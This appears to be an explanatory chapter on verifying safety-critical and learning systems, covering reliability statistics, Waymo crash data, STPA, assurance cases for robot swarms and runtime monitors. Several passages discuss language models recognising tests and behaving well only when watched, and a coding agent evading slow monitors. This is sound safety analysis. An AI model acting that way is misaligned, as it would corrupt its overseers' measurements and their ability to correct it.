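The last row is the usual target for catastrophic failures in airliners. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain why this target is reasonable. A system that only just met it would still have about a 10% chance of failing at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and each aircraft has many such systems.

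### Two papers from 1993

Butler and Finelli reached much the same conclusion that year in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They used a target ten times as strict, one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. If 10,000 copies of a system that met this target ran continuously, the first failure would take 114 years on average, and a good estimate of the rate would require several failures.

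One possible shortcut that Littlewood and Strigini examine is to fix faults as they appear and extrapolate the improvement. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after programmers had removed one bug to 0.08% after they had removed six. If the trend continued, they would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini explain that faults that cause frequent failures show up first, so each remaining fault takes longer to find and fixing it improves reliability less. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

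The other shortcut is to have separate teams write several versions of a program and let the versions vote. As with the two coolant pumps, the benefit depends on how independently the versions fail. When John Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Engineers would therefore have to measure the rate of joint failures directly, which takes as long as testing a single program to the same standard.

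According to Littlewood and Strigini, if engineers start with no view about a system's failure rate, t hours without failure give it only an even chance of running for another t hours without failure. More generally, the chance of another s hours without failure is t/(t + s). After 1,000 hours without failure, a system has a 99% chance of surviving the next 10 hours, but only a 1% chance of surviving the next 99,000.

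Engineers usually have other evidence, such as a simple design or a proof. But to conclude after 1,000 hours of testing that a system will probably last a million hours, they would essentially have to believe it before testing began. A development method's good record doesn't justify that much confidence. If the method has succeeded in all ten projects so far, the corresponding estimate of its chance of success in the eleventh is 11/12, or 92%.

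Littlewood and Strigini argue that people who built extremely reliable software would not know they had done so until it had been in use for a very long time, though neither they nor Butler and Finelli claim that such software is impossible. Littlewood and Strigini suggest designing the rest of the system so that it does not depend on such software, and cite British nuclear guidelines in which the assumed failure rate was never lower than one in 10,000 demands. Butler and Finelli see a choice between loosening the targets and giving up on measuring reliability by experiment, and dislike both options. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing at its top safety level, while recognising that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

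Testing works much better for systems that act rarely. To support a claim that a reactor's shutdown software fails at most once in 10,000 demands, engineers need 30,000 successful trials, which would take about three weeks at one simulated emergency a minute. Flight control software handles ten or more inputs a second in normal use, so engineers can't speed up its tests much.

### Three assumptions

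The arithmetic depends on three assumptions:

1. The test conditions match the conditions of use.
2. The system does not change.
3. Engineers count failures correctly.

A small difference between test conditions and real use can greatly change how often a system fails. Suppose a driverless car fails once in a million miles on dry roads and once in 10,000 miles in snow. If 1% of the test miles are snowy, it will fail about twice per million miles in testing. In a city where 20% of the miles are snowy, it will fail about 21 times per million. An engineer could correct the estimate in this example because both rates are known, but Littlewood and Strigini knew of no general way to convert software's reliability in one environment into its reliability in another.

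Adaptation breaks the second assumption. Suppose a controller has run for 3 million hours without failing, which supports a failure rate below 1 per million hours, and then changes itself. If engineers have no idea what the change could have done, they have to start testing again from zero. More often they know something, and might be 99% sure that the change was harmless but see a 1% chance that it introduced a fault that causes a failure every 1,000 hours. That chance adds 1 per 100,000 hours to the expected failure rate, which is ten times the bound that took 3 million hours to establish.

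A fairly short retest can recover most of the loss. A fault that bad has less than a 1% chance of staying hidden for 5,000 hours, so after 5,000 hours without a failure, the remaining doubt adds less than 1 in 10 million. If 10,000 controllers made the same change, they could finish the retest together in half an hour. But if each controller adapts in its own way, one controller's test hours are weak evidence about the others. Each then needs its own 5,000 hours, or about seven months, and may have changed again by the end.

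Littlewood and Strigini warn that there is no limit to how much worse a bad fix can make a program, so even after an ordinary repair, engineers can regain their confidence in it only by running it for a long time. Butler and Finelli add that a failure rate that varies over time needs even more testing than a constant one, because engineers must estimate it separately for each moment of interest.

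Missed failures also weaken the bound. If engineers notice only half of all failures, n trials with no reported failures put the upper bound on the failure rate at 6/n instead of 3/n. For example, a July 2026 count of OpenAI's incidents would have omitted the June wallet payment, which OpenAI found only in September.

### Evidence from driverless cars

In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, estimated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they were no more deadly than human drivers. Road deaths in the United States were about 1.09 per 100 million miles, so by the rule of three, driverless cars would need to travel 275 million miles without a death. A test fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour, would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

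The fleets grew far beyond 100 cars. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel by the end of June 2026. It compares its crashes with those that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. Its published reductions imply roughly these numbers:

| Worst outcome of the crash | Waymo | Human drivers | Reduction |
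|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% |
| An airbag opened in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% |
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% |

Three crashes are enough to support a comparison with human drivers. By the bound for three failures, Waymo's long-run average over this distance is unlikely to exceed about eight crashes, which is less than a seventh of the human figure.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an independent research group, found a smaller but still large benefit in earlier data. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (IIHS, 2026) covers about 50 million driverless miles up to 2024. Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes than human drivers and 81% fewer crashes with injuries. Results ranged from 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix to 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small.

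The IIHS researchers had to do a lot of work to count crashes fairly. Companies had to report even trivial incidents, such as a car scraping its underside as it entered a car park, whereas people fail to report about half of all their crashes and a third of those with injuries. The researchers examined 736 crashes that several companies' vehicles had on public roads with the automation engaged, and judged that a person would probably have reported only 22% of them to the police. They could calculate crash rates only for Waymo, because the other companies did not publish their driverless mileage.

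Waymo raises the injury crash figure for human drivers to allow for the third of these crashes that go unreported. This correction is uncertain, but without it Waymo's cars would still have about 74% fewer injury crashes than human drivers.

The evidence is weaker on deaths. Waymo includes them in its other categories but does not report them separately. Alongside its data to December 2025, Waymo explained that it had not driven far enough for a statistically meaningful comparison. At the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used, about three people would have died over 271 million miles. Even with no deaths, the record would therefore fall just short of the 95% standard.

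The comparison also leaves out freeways, and the cities in the December data get almost no snow. The results show that replacing average drivers in these areas has reduced crashes, which matters most to a city deciding whether to allow Waymo's cars. But the human figures include drunk, tired and distracted drivers, so the results do not show that the cars are safer than a sober, attentive person.

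Waymo's software has also changed repeatedly, which violates the second assumption. Waymo pools the miles from all versions because dividing them would leave too little data on each, so its figures describe a series of versions rather than the one now on the road. This is manageable for common crashes. Human drivers would have about 75 crashes with injuries over 20 million miles, so a new version that was no better than they were would soon be noticeable. But they would have only about four crashes with serious injuries over the same distance, too few to reveal a modest change.

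Waymo's recent record is encouraging. Its cars drove about 100 million miles between the December and June figures. Human drivers would have had about 20 crashes with serious injuries over that distance, but Waymo's total stayed at three. Some recent crashes may be missing from the count, because Waymo uses police reports to decide whether an injury was serious and marks a case "unknown" if it cannot get the report in time.

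Waymo could gather this evidence for its cars because human drivers crash fairly often. Assuming an average speed of 25 miles an hour, they have about one serious crash per 190,000 hours of driving, a rate some 5,000 times the airliner target. But most of the evidence came from carrying passengers, so it could not have justified the first passenger trip. For that decision, Waymo relies on a safety case, a structured argument prepared before release.

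### Average and consistent performance

Tests of language models usually report how often a model gives the right answer on one try. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured how consistently 18 models answered simple questions, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The 544 questions form 136 groups of four close variants. Each model answered every question six times. The paper uses these results to calculate the chance that a model would answer all four variants in a group correctly four times each, or 16 correct answers in a row.

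The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on one try, but on average they got all 16 answers right 86% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best, at 92.4%. Its lead over Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 grew from 6.6 percentage points on one try to 29.4 on all 16.

If a model had an independent 3% chance of error on each answer, it would get all 16 right only 61% of the time. The best models did better than this because their errors were concentrated on particular questions. Across all the models, about half the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong every time, and the rest from questions that it sometimes got right.

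An error that happens every time is easy to find if the tester asks the right question. In one group of questions about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variant, which produced 78 wrong answers in 108 attempts. The other three variants together produced 11. A tester who had tried only those three would have had little warning of the failures on the fourth. Littlewood and Strigini describe the same difficulty with ordinary software. Although a bridge that holds 50 tonnes will also hold 40, a program that handles one input correctly may fail on a very similar one.

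These scores don't measure how often models fail in everyday use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of several earlier models had got wrong. The scores also don't show that people are more consistent. People got 90.8% of the original questions right on one try, but nobody asked them to answer all the variants repeatedly. The test is also far too small to provide much evidence about rare failures. By the rule of three, even a perfect score on 544 independent questions would support only an error rate below about 1 in 180.

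Unlike pumps, some language models show signs of recognising tests, for instance by writing in their reasoning that a task looks artificial. This does not prove that they behave differently in tests, but if they do, the first assumption fails because test conditions no longer match use. Suppose an agent breaks its rules in 1% of real tasks, but recognises nine out of ten tests and always behaves well in those. Testers would measure a rate of 0.1%, and running more tests would only make them more confident in the wrong figure. They would do better to make the tests harder to tell from ordinary work, or to count failures in real use, as Waymo does, although those failures may already have caused harm.

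## Finding hazards and limiting adaptation

Testing reveals little about rare failures, so engineers also search designs for hazards, write down why they believe a system is safe enough, and restrict what it can do in case they are wrong.

### The four steps of STPA

The analysts who examined the missile defence system asked which commands could be dangerous and what could trigger them. Leveson's method for doing this is system-theoretic process analysis (STPA). Leveson and Thomas (2018), in *STPA Handbook*, divide it into four steps:

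1. Name the losses that the people concerned will not accept, and the hazards that lead to them. A hazard is a state of the whole system that will cause a loss if outside conditions are bad enough.
2. Draw the control structure, which shows who or what gives commands and what information comes back.
3. List the unsafe control actions, which are commands that lead to a hazard in a particular situation.
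4. Find the loss scenarios, which explain why a controller might give an unsafe command, or why a safe command might have no effect.

The method is meant to find accidents like one on Washington State's car ferries. A rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved with its engine off. The ferries' motion triggered the devices, so nobody could drive the cars ashore. The ferry system stopped until enough tow trucks arrived.

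### A warehouse swarm

Suppose 30 robots carry shelves around a warehouse. Each follows local traffic rules, and no central computer plans their routes. A lane 2.5 metres wide leads to a fire exit, and the robots, which are 0.6 metres wide, sometimes cross it.

The owner will not accept injuries or a long halt in deliveries. One hazard is that robots leave less than 1 metre of the lane clear while people are in the building. Another is that a moving robot comes too close to a person. A fire does not count as a hazard here, because the designers cannot control when one starts. A broken motor does not count either, because it is only one possible cause of a blocked lane. Reversing the first hazard gives the safety constraint that at least 1 metre must stay clear whenever people are inside. If it is violated, somebody or something must notice and clear the lane.

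The control structure for this example is short:

| Controller | Commands | Information received |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | "Clear the lane"; how many robots to run | Deliveries per hour; fault reports from robots |
| Software in each robot | Drive, turn, stop | Its own distance sensors; positions of robots within 5 metres |

The table already reveals a problem. Neither controller receives the clear width of the lane, so neither can tell whether the hazard exists.

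Leveson and Thomas list four ways in which a command can be unsafe, and say that there are no others. For "clear the lane", they give these results:

| Type | Unsafe control action |
|---|---|
| Not given | The supervisor does not give the command when robots leave less than 1 metre clear |
| Given | The supervisor gives it while people are walking in the aisle that the robots will use to leave |
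| Wrong time or order | The supervisor gives it only after people have reached the blocked lane |
| Wrong duration | The supervisor cancels it before everyone is out, and the robots return |

The analyst does the same for the robots' own commands. Stopping is usually a robot's safest action, but it is unsafe in the lane if other robots have already stopped there.

The last step is to explain how these things could happen:

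- The packing stations are busy, so robots wait in the lane. One robot against the wall leaves 1.9 metres clear, two side by side leave 1.3, and three leave 0.7. Each has obeyed the rule to stop when the way ahead is full.
- The supervisor does not clear the lane, because the screen shows only faults and all three robots report that they are healthy.
- The supervisor gives the command, but each robot waits for its neighbour to move first.
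- The fire alarm cuts power to the wireless network, and robots stop wherever they are when they lose contact.

The fire alarm scenario resembles a real failure that Leveson and Thomas describe. An airliner had a system to draw smoke away from its batteries. In 2013, a battery malfunction shut down the unit that powered the smoke system.

In a failure modes and effects analysis, the analyst would go through the robot's motor, radio and sensors, and would correctly conclude that a broken motor could leave a robot in the lane but that 1.9 metres would remain clear. The analysis would have no row for three working robots that stop side by side, or for robots that all wait for one another. A fault tree with "exit blocked" at the top could include both, but only if the analyst thought of them. STPA's list of questions makes the analyst more likely to do so.

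The scenarios also suggest changes to the design. A rule could let a robot enter the lane only when there is room for it on the far side. A camera could measure the clear width and warn the supervisor. A robot that loses contact could finish crossing before it stops. But that last rule would keep robots moving just when people are running for the exit, so the analyst would need to return to the third step and examine it.

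Leveson and Thomas note that an STPA control structure does not usually show which parts are physically close together. This is a weakness for analysing swarms, because two robots can trap each other without exchanging any commands. The analyst has to remember to consider such interactions.

They also report that in many comparisons STPA found every cause that older methods found, plus others, and took less time and money. Leveson created STPA, and some of the comparisons come from workshops devoted to it, so the claim needs support from people with less at stake.

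### STPA for learned systems

A trained network is harder to draw as a control structure, because its decisions do not come from separate parts with separate jobs. Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026), in *RL-STPA*, divided the mission instead. They trained a simulated delivery drone by reinforcement learning, then analysed its flight through a forest in three phases: travel, avoiding obstacles, and landing. For the obstacle phase they listed unsafe actions, such as turning too late or too little, and tested the drone in rising wind:

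| Wind (metres per second) | Flights that got past the obstacle |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 2.25 | 100% |
| 4.5 | 95% |
| 9 | 55% |
| 18 | 40% |

They concluded that the drone was safe to use in winds up to 4.5 metres per second, around obstacles like those in training. The evidence is thin, because they describe sets of 20 flights, and one failure in 20 is compatible with a true failure rate of about 20%. In calm air, every flight counted as a success, even though the drone came closer to a tree than the 0.25-metre minimum. Coming too close to an obstacle was the first hazard on their list, so the success rate did not measure the hazard they had set out to prevent. They planned to retrain the drone with more wind and a penalty for flying too close, but did not report the results.

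Used this way, STPA is mainly a guide to what to test. Senczyszyn and colleagues say it is not guaranteed to find every way the drone might fail.

Its older use, on people and organisations, may suit advanced AI better. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) studies an imaginary AI company whose coding agent can change the company's own software. The control structure has three controllers: a safety team, the software engineers and the agent. In one unsafe control action, the safety team shuts the agent down too late. This can happen even when nothing is broken, because the team may have to wait for approval or the warning may be sitting in a queue.

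Delay can make a good control useless. If an agent changes the software every two minutes and its monitor takes half an hour to raise an alarm, the agent makes 15 changes before the alarm sounds.

Carlucci and colleagues combined STPA with a method for finding problems in ordinary work. For example, over several months a company might grant a few exceptions to its access rules, delete alerts that never catch anything, and give each reviewer more code to read. Each decision may be sensible, but the company makes all of them under the same pressure to work faster. That pressure is another shared cause, so the safeguards weaken together.

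A comparison of the safety policies that AI companies publish found that they name someone who can widen the use of a model before an audit, but nobody with the matching power to narrow it. A company may have such a person without naming them in its public documents.

The study relied on public material, did not confirm that any of the hazards occur, and did not rank them. Carlucci and colleagues accept that other analysts would draw a different control structure and find different hazards. The method for studying ordinary work assumes that nobody is trying to defeat the controls, so it does not cover an agent that deliberately evades its monitor.

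Researchers used language models to suggest scenarios, then checked the suggestions themselves. Using a language model this way can introduce new hazards. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to a tool that uses a language model for hazard analysis. The hazards include someone tampering with a description to steer the analysis, and a report being emailed before its errors are resolved. Developers who want to do the analysis by hand can use the guideline in *From Silos to Systems* (2024), which adapts STPA to AI systems, whose workings are opaque and whose abilities are uncertain.

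### Assurance cases for learning and for swarms

Engineers write an assurance case to show that they have dealt with the hazards they listed. It is an argument like Waymo's safety case. The top claim might be "the swarm is safe to operate in this warehouse". Narrower claims, such as "the exit lane stays clear", support it, and each of those is supported by evidence such as test results. A reader who doubts the conclusion can find the claim or evidence that seems weak.

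In 2021, researchers at the University of York published AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), which is guidance for machine-learning components. Its six stages run alongside development and cover scope, safety requirements, data, model learning, verification and deployment. Each stage produces evidence and part of the safety argument. AMLAS applies to models that learn from labelled examples before use, so it does not address systems that keep learning afterwards.

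Abeywickrama and colleagues adapted AMLAS in their AERoS process for swarms, where the difficulty comes from emergence instead of learning. Their example is the robot cloakroom, which would serve events with between 50 and 10,000 visitors:

| Stage | What the designers do | Cloakroom example |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Describe the hazards, the surroundings and the swarm | Robots could block an important path |
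| Requirements | Set measurable limits for the whole swarm | In a day, no collisions above 0.5 metres per second without faults, and at most one with faults |
| Data | Decide what the tests must cover and how to score them | Tests include slopes and radio failures; a box counts as delivered only when all four feet are in the zone |
| Behaviour | Write or evolve local rules, then test what the group does | A lower top speed could reduce collisions |
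| Verification | Check each requirement with a suitable method | Simulate faulty wheels; calculate how long robots are likely to stand still |
| Deployment | List likely differences between tests and real use, then try real robots | Use a controlled storage area, with a way to shut down the whole swarm |

The second stage makes the claim of graceful degradation specific enough to test. The designers set limits for collisions, standing still and human safety under each of three conditions: normal operation, operation with stated faults, and the worst case they will accept. For example, fewer than 10% of the robots may be standing still outside the delivery area at any time in normal operation, and fewer than 20% in the worst case.

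A safety expert reviewed the requirements, and the team checked all but one of them in a simulation of a laboratory 4 metres square. The exception was a requirement that the swarm operate only where people carry devices that identify their location to the robots. Several other requirements may depend on this one, including a speed limit of 0.25 metres per second within 3 metres of a visitor. At an event with 10,000 people, some would surely leave the device at home or let its battery run down. The paper does not work through all six stages in full, so it shows what an assurance case for a swarm would contain but does not provide a finished one.

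### Checking the cloakroom

The team later tested part of the case in *Autonomous Robotic Swarms* (Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues, 2024). Five robots had to find three carriers in an arena 3.7 metres square and bring them back. The robots had to stay out of a zone in front of a fire exit, and no more than one at a time could enter a buffer around it.

They ran 1,000 trials in a simple simulation and ten in a detailed one, each lasting 200 seconds. They used the results to build a mathematical model of the swarm. The model tracks the number of robots searching, carrying or avoiding one another, rather than each robot individually. A program called a model checker then examined every state the model could reach. Finally, they ran five trials with real robots.

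The swarm broke the rule about the exit in every kind of test. The average times per trial were:

| Situation | Detailed simulation (seconds) | Real robots (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| A robot in the forbidden zone | 46 | 73 |
| More than one robot in the buffer | 11 | 44 |
| A single robot in the buffer | 31 | 80 |

Abeywickrama and colleagues argue that agreement between methods gives more confidence than any one method alone. That is right, but the model checker adds less than it seems to, because its model came from the simulation data and any mistake in the simulations would reappear in it. The trials with real robots are the more independent check, and they produced noticeably worse results. Five trials are too few to say exactly how much worse the results were, and the tracking cameras sometimes lost sight of a robot, once for almost 23 seconds.

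The violation was predictable, because the robots wandered at random and could not detect the exit. The forbidden zone covers about 11.5% of the floor. If each of the five robots were equally likely to be anywhere in the arena, independently of the others, at least one would be in the zone about 46% of the time, or 91 seconds per trial. The actual figure was 73 seconds. An analyst drawing the control structure would probably have noticed, before anyone built a simulation, that no robot received the exit's position.

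The researchers suggest putting a radio beacon at the exit so that robots can avoid the exit. They did not test this, but they now have a way to do so. The simulations also showed that robots were more often avoiding one another than doing their jobs, which could keep the swarm busy without making progress. Random time limits on avoidance might help.

### Limits in place of prediction

In May 2016 a student F-16 pilot passed out over Arizona during a turn at almost nine times the force of gravity, and the jet dived from over 5,100 metres to under 2,500 in less than ten seconds. A system called Auto GCAS calculated that the jet was about to hit the ground, rolled it level and pulled up. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) begins with this rescue because Auto GCAS could prevent the crash without identifying what had gone wrong. It needed only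 the jet's position and motion, a map of the ground and a manoeuvre that would avoid a crash.

In the Simplex architecture, the best-known form of runtime assurance, a complex controller does the normal work, a monitor checks for danger, and a simple backup takes over when necessary. *Certified Control* (2021) gives the example of the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated main controller and a second one based on the control laws of the older 747.

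The monitor has to act before the system breaks a limit. Suppose a robot moves towards a wall at speed v and can brake at a rate a. It needs a distance of v²/2a to stop. At 2 metres per second, with braking of 2 metres per second squared, that is 1 metre:

| Distance from the wall | Situation |
|---|---|
| 3 metres | Safe: the complex controller can continue |
| 1.2 metres | The backup must brake within a tenth of a second |
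| 0.5 metres | The robot has hit nothing yet, but a collision is certain |

The monitor must therefore identify the states from which the backup can still recover, as well as the forbidden states. Identifying the recoverable states depends on a model of the system. For example, on a wet floor where the brakes are half as effective, the robot needs 2 metres to stop. If the monitor still applies the brakes 1.2 metres from the wall, and they take a tenth of a second to respond, the robot hits the wall at about 1.4 metres per second. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues warn that the guarantees become invalid when the real system differs significantly from its model.

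Some monitors change each command by the smallest amount that keeps the system safe, which gives smoother control than switching controllers. In a car, such a monitor might limit acceleration towards an obstacle but leave the steering alone.

Runtime assurance is attractive for a system that learns because engineers do not have to prove anything about the complex controller. If the controller changes, the proof about the monitor and backup still holds. For example, a robot's network could change every night, and its brakes would still need 1 metre to stop it. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues nevertheless intend runtime assurance to add to confidence in the main controller, not replace it.

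Because learned components can share faults, *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) favours a backup that uses different algorithms or sensors from the main system. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) drop the requirement to prove in advance that the backup is safe, and instead use checks while the system runs. In one case study they proved that groups of F-16s flown by neural networks would not collide, although the networks sometimes gave unsafe commands.

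### What the monitor must sense

*Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) shows how much information and backup a monitor may need. It describes a hypothetical flight test in which a neural network would fly one aircraft into formation with another. The monitor would receive the state of both aircraft and the network's next command, and would keep the aircraft from colliding or leaving the test area. A second set of limits could switch off the experimental system, and a safety pilot could take control at any time. Even so, the test would take place only in daylight and clear weather, and the safety pilot would take over if other traffic came close.

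STPA was applied to the whole arrangement, which is sensible because a monitor is also a controller and, like any other, can act too late or on bad information.

In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) explain why some safety properties cannot be monitored. They may depend on a physical state that no sensor reveals, on future behaviour, or on information that is unavailable at the time. Others take too long to calculate.

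The warehouse exit is a borderline case. A camera could measure the clear width, but the obvious backup, stopping all the robots, would be wrong if three were already in the lane, because they would stay there. The monitor would have to act when the second robot entered, while 1.3 metres was still clear, and the backup would have to drive robots out of the lane. Smoke might also block the camera's view when people needed the exit.

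Runtime assurance suits flying because height, speed and direction are all measurable, the laws of motion are well known, and a pull-up usually helps. It is harder to apply to a chatbot that gradually persuades a lonely person to stop seeing friends. The harm may take months, no sensor measures it, and nobody can say at which message the conversation became harmful. A safe reply today would not undo the earlier ones. A company could ask another model to score each conversation, and this might catch many bad ones. But that model would also be a learned system that makes errors, so it could not serve as the simple, verified monitor that the argument for runtime assurance requires. Zheng and colleagues similarly note that warning thresholds that engineers set from test results are useful evidence but not formal guarantees.

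Some harms by software agents are easier to limit because ordinary software controls the actions that cause them. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (2026) proposes using STPA to find the hazards, then controlling where information can go. For example, a program could label everything an agent reads and, once the agent has opened a patient's record, block its emails to addresses outside the hospital. This works whatever the agent intends, as long as the labels are right and the agent has no other way to send data. It does not ensure that the agent's summary of the record is correct.

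### Changes approved in advance

A regulator can also limit how a system changes. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets the maker of a medical device submit a "predetermined change control plan" with its application. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can later make the changes described in it without applying again. Congress gave the FDA explicit power to authorise these plans in December 2022.

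Under the agency's guidance, makers of devices that use AI should describe the planned changes, explain how they will develop and test them, and assess their benefits and risks. Makers should also explain whether updates will be automatic and whether every device will get the same ones.

A test that compares each update only with the previous version can let small losses add up. Suppose a program finds 95% of the bleeds in a set of brain scans when the agency authorises it, and the plan allows monthly retraining as long as this rate drops by no more than 1 percentage point from one version to the next. Every update could pass, and after a year the program might find only 83%. Comparing each version with the authorised one would prevent this. The maker would also need fresh scans from time to time, because repeatedly choosing versions by their scores on the same scans would gradually favour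 those that happen to do well on them.

Such a plan works best when the device learns in steps, so that each version can be tested before anyone uses it. It works poorly for a device that changes after every patient. It also covers only the changes the maker anticipated, so a hospital that bought an unusual new scanner might have to wait for another application.

Aviation regulators have been more cautious about systems that learn during operation. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's guidance of March 2024 deals with models that developers train and then freeze for approval. The US Federal Aviation Administration's roadmap of July 2024 distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed, from "learning" AI, which changes during operation, and treats their safety as separate problems. Both documents are part of longer programmes, so a designer would need to check for later rules before relying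 on them.

For road vehicles, UN Regulation No. 156 requires carmakers to manage software updates and to assess whether an update affects anything the authorities have approved. This requires someone to prepare each update and examine it before it is installed. A car that adjusted its own neural network weights after each journey would leave no time for that examination. A carmaker could instead collect data from all its cars, train one new version and test it before sending it out, so the fleet would still learn from experience.
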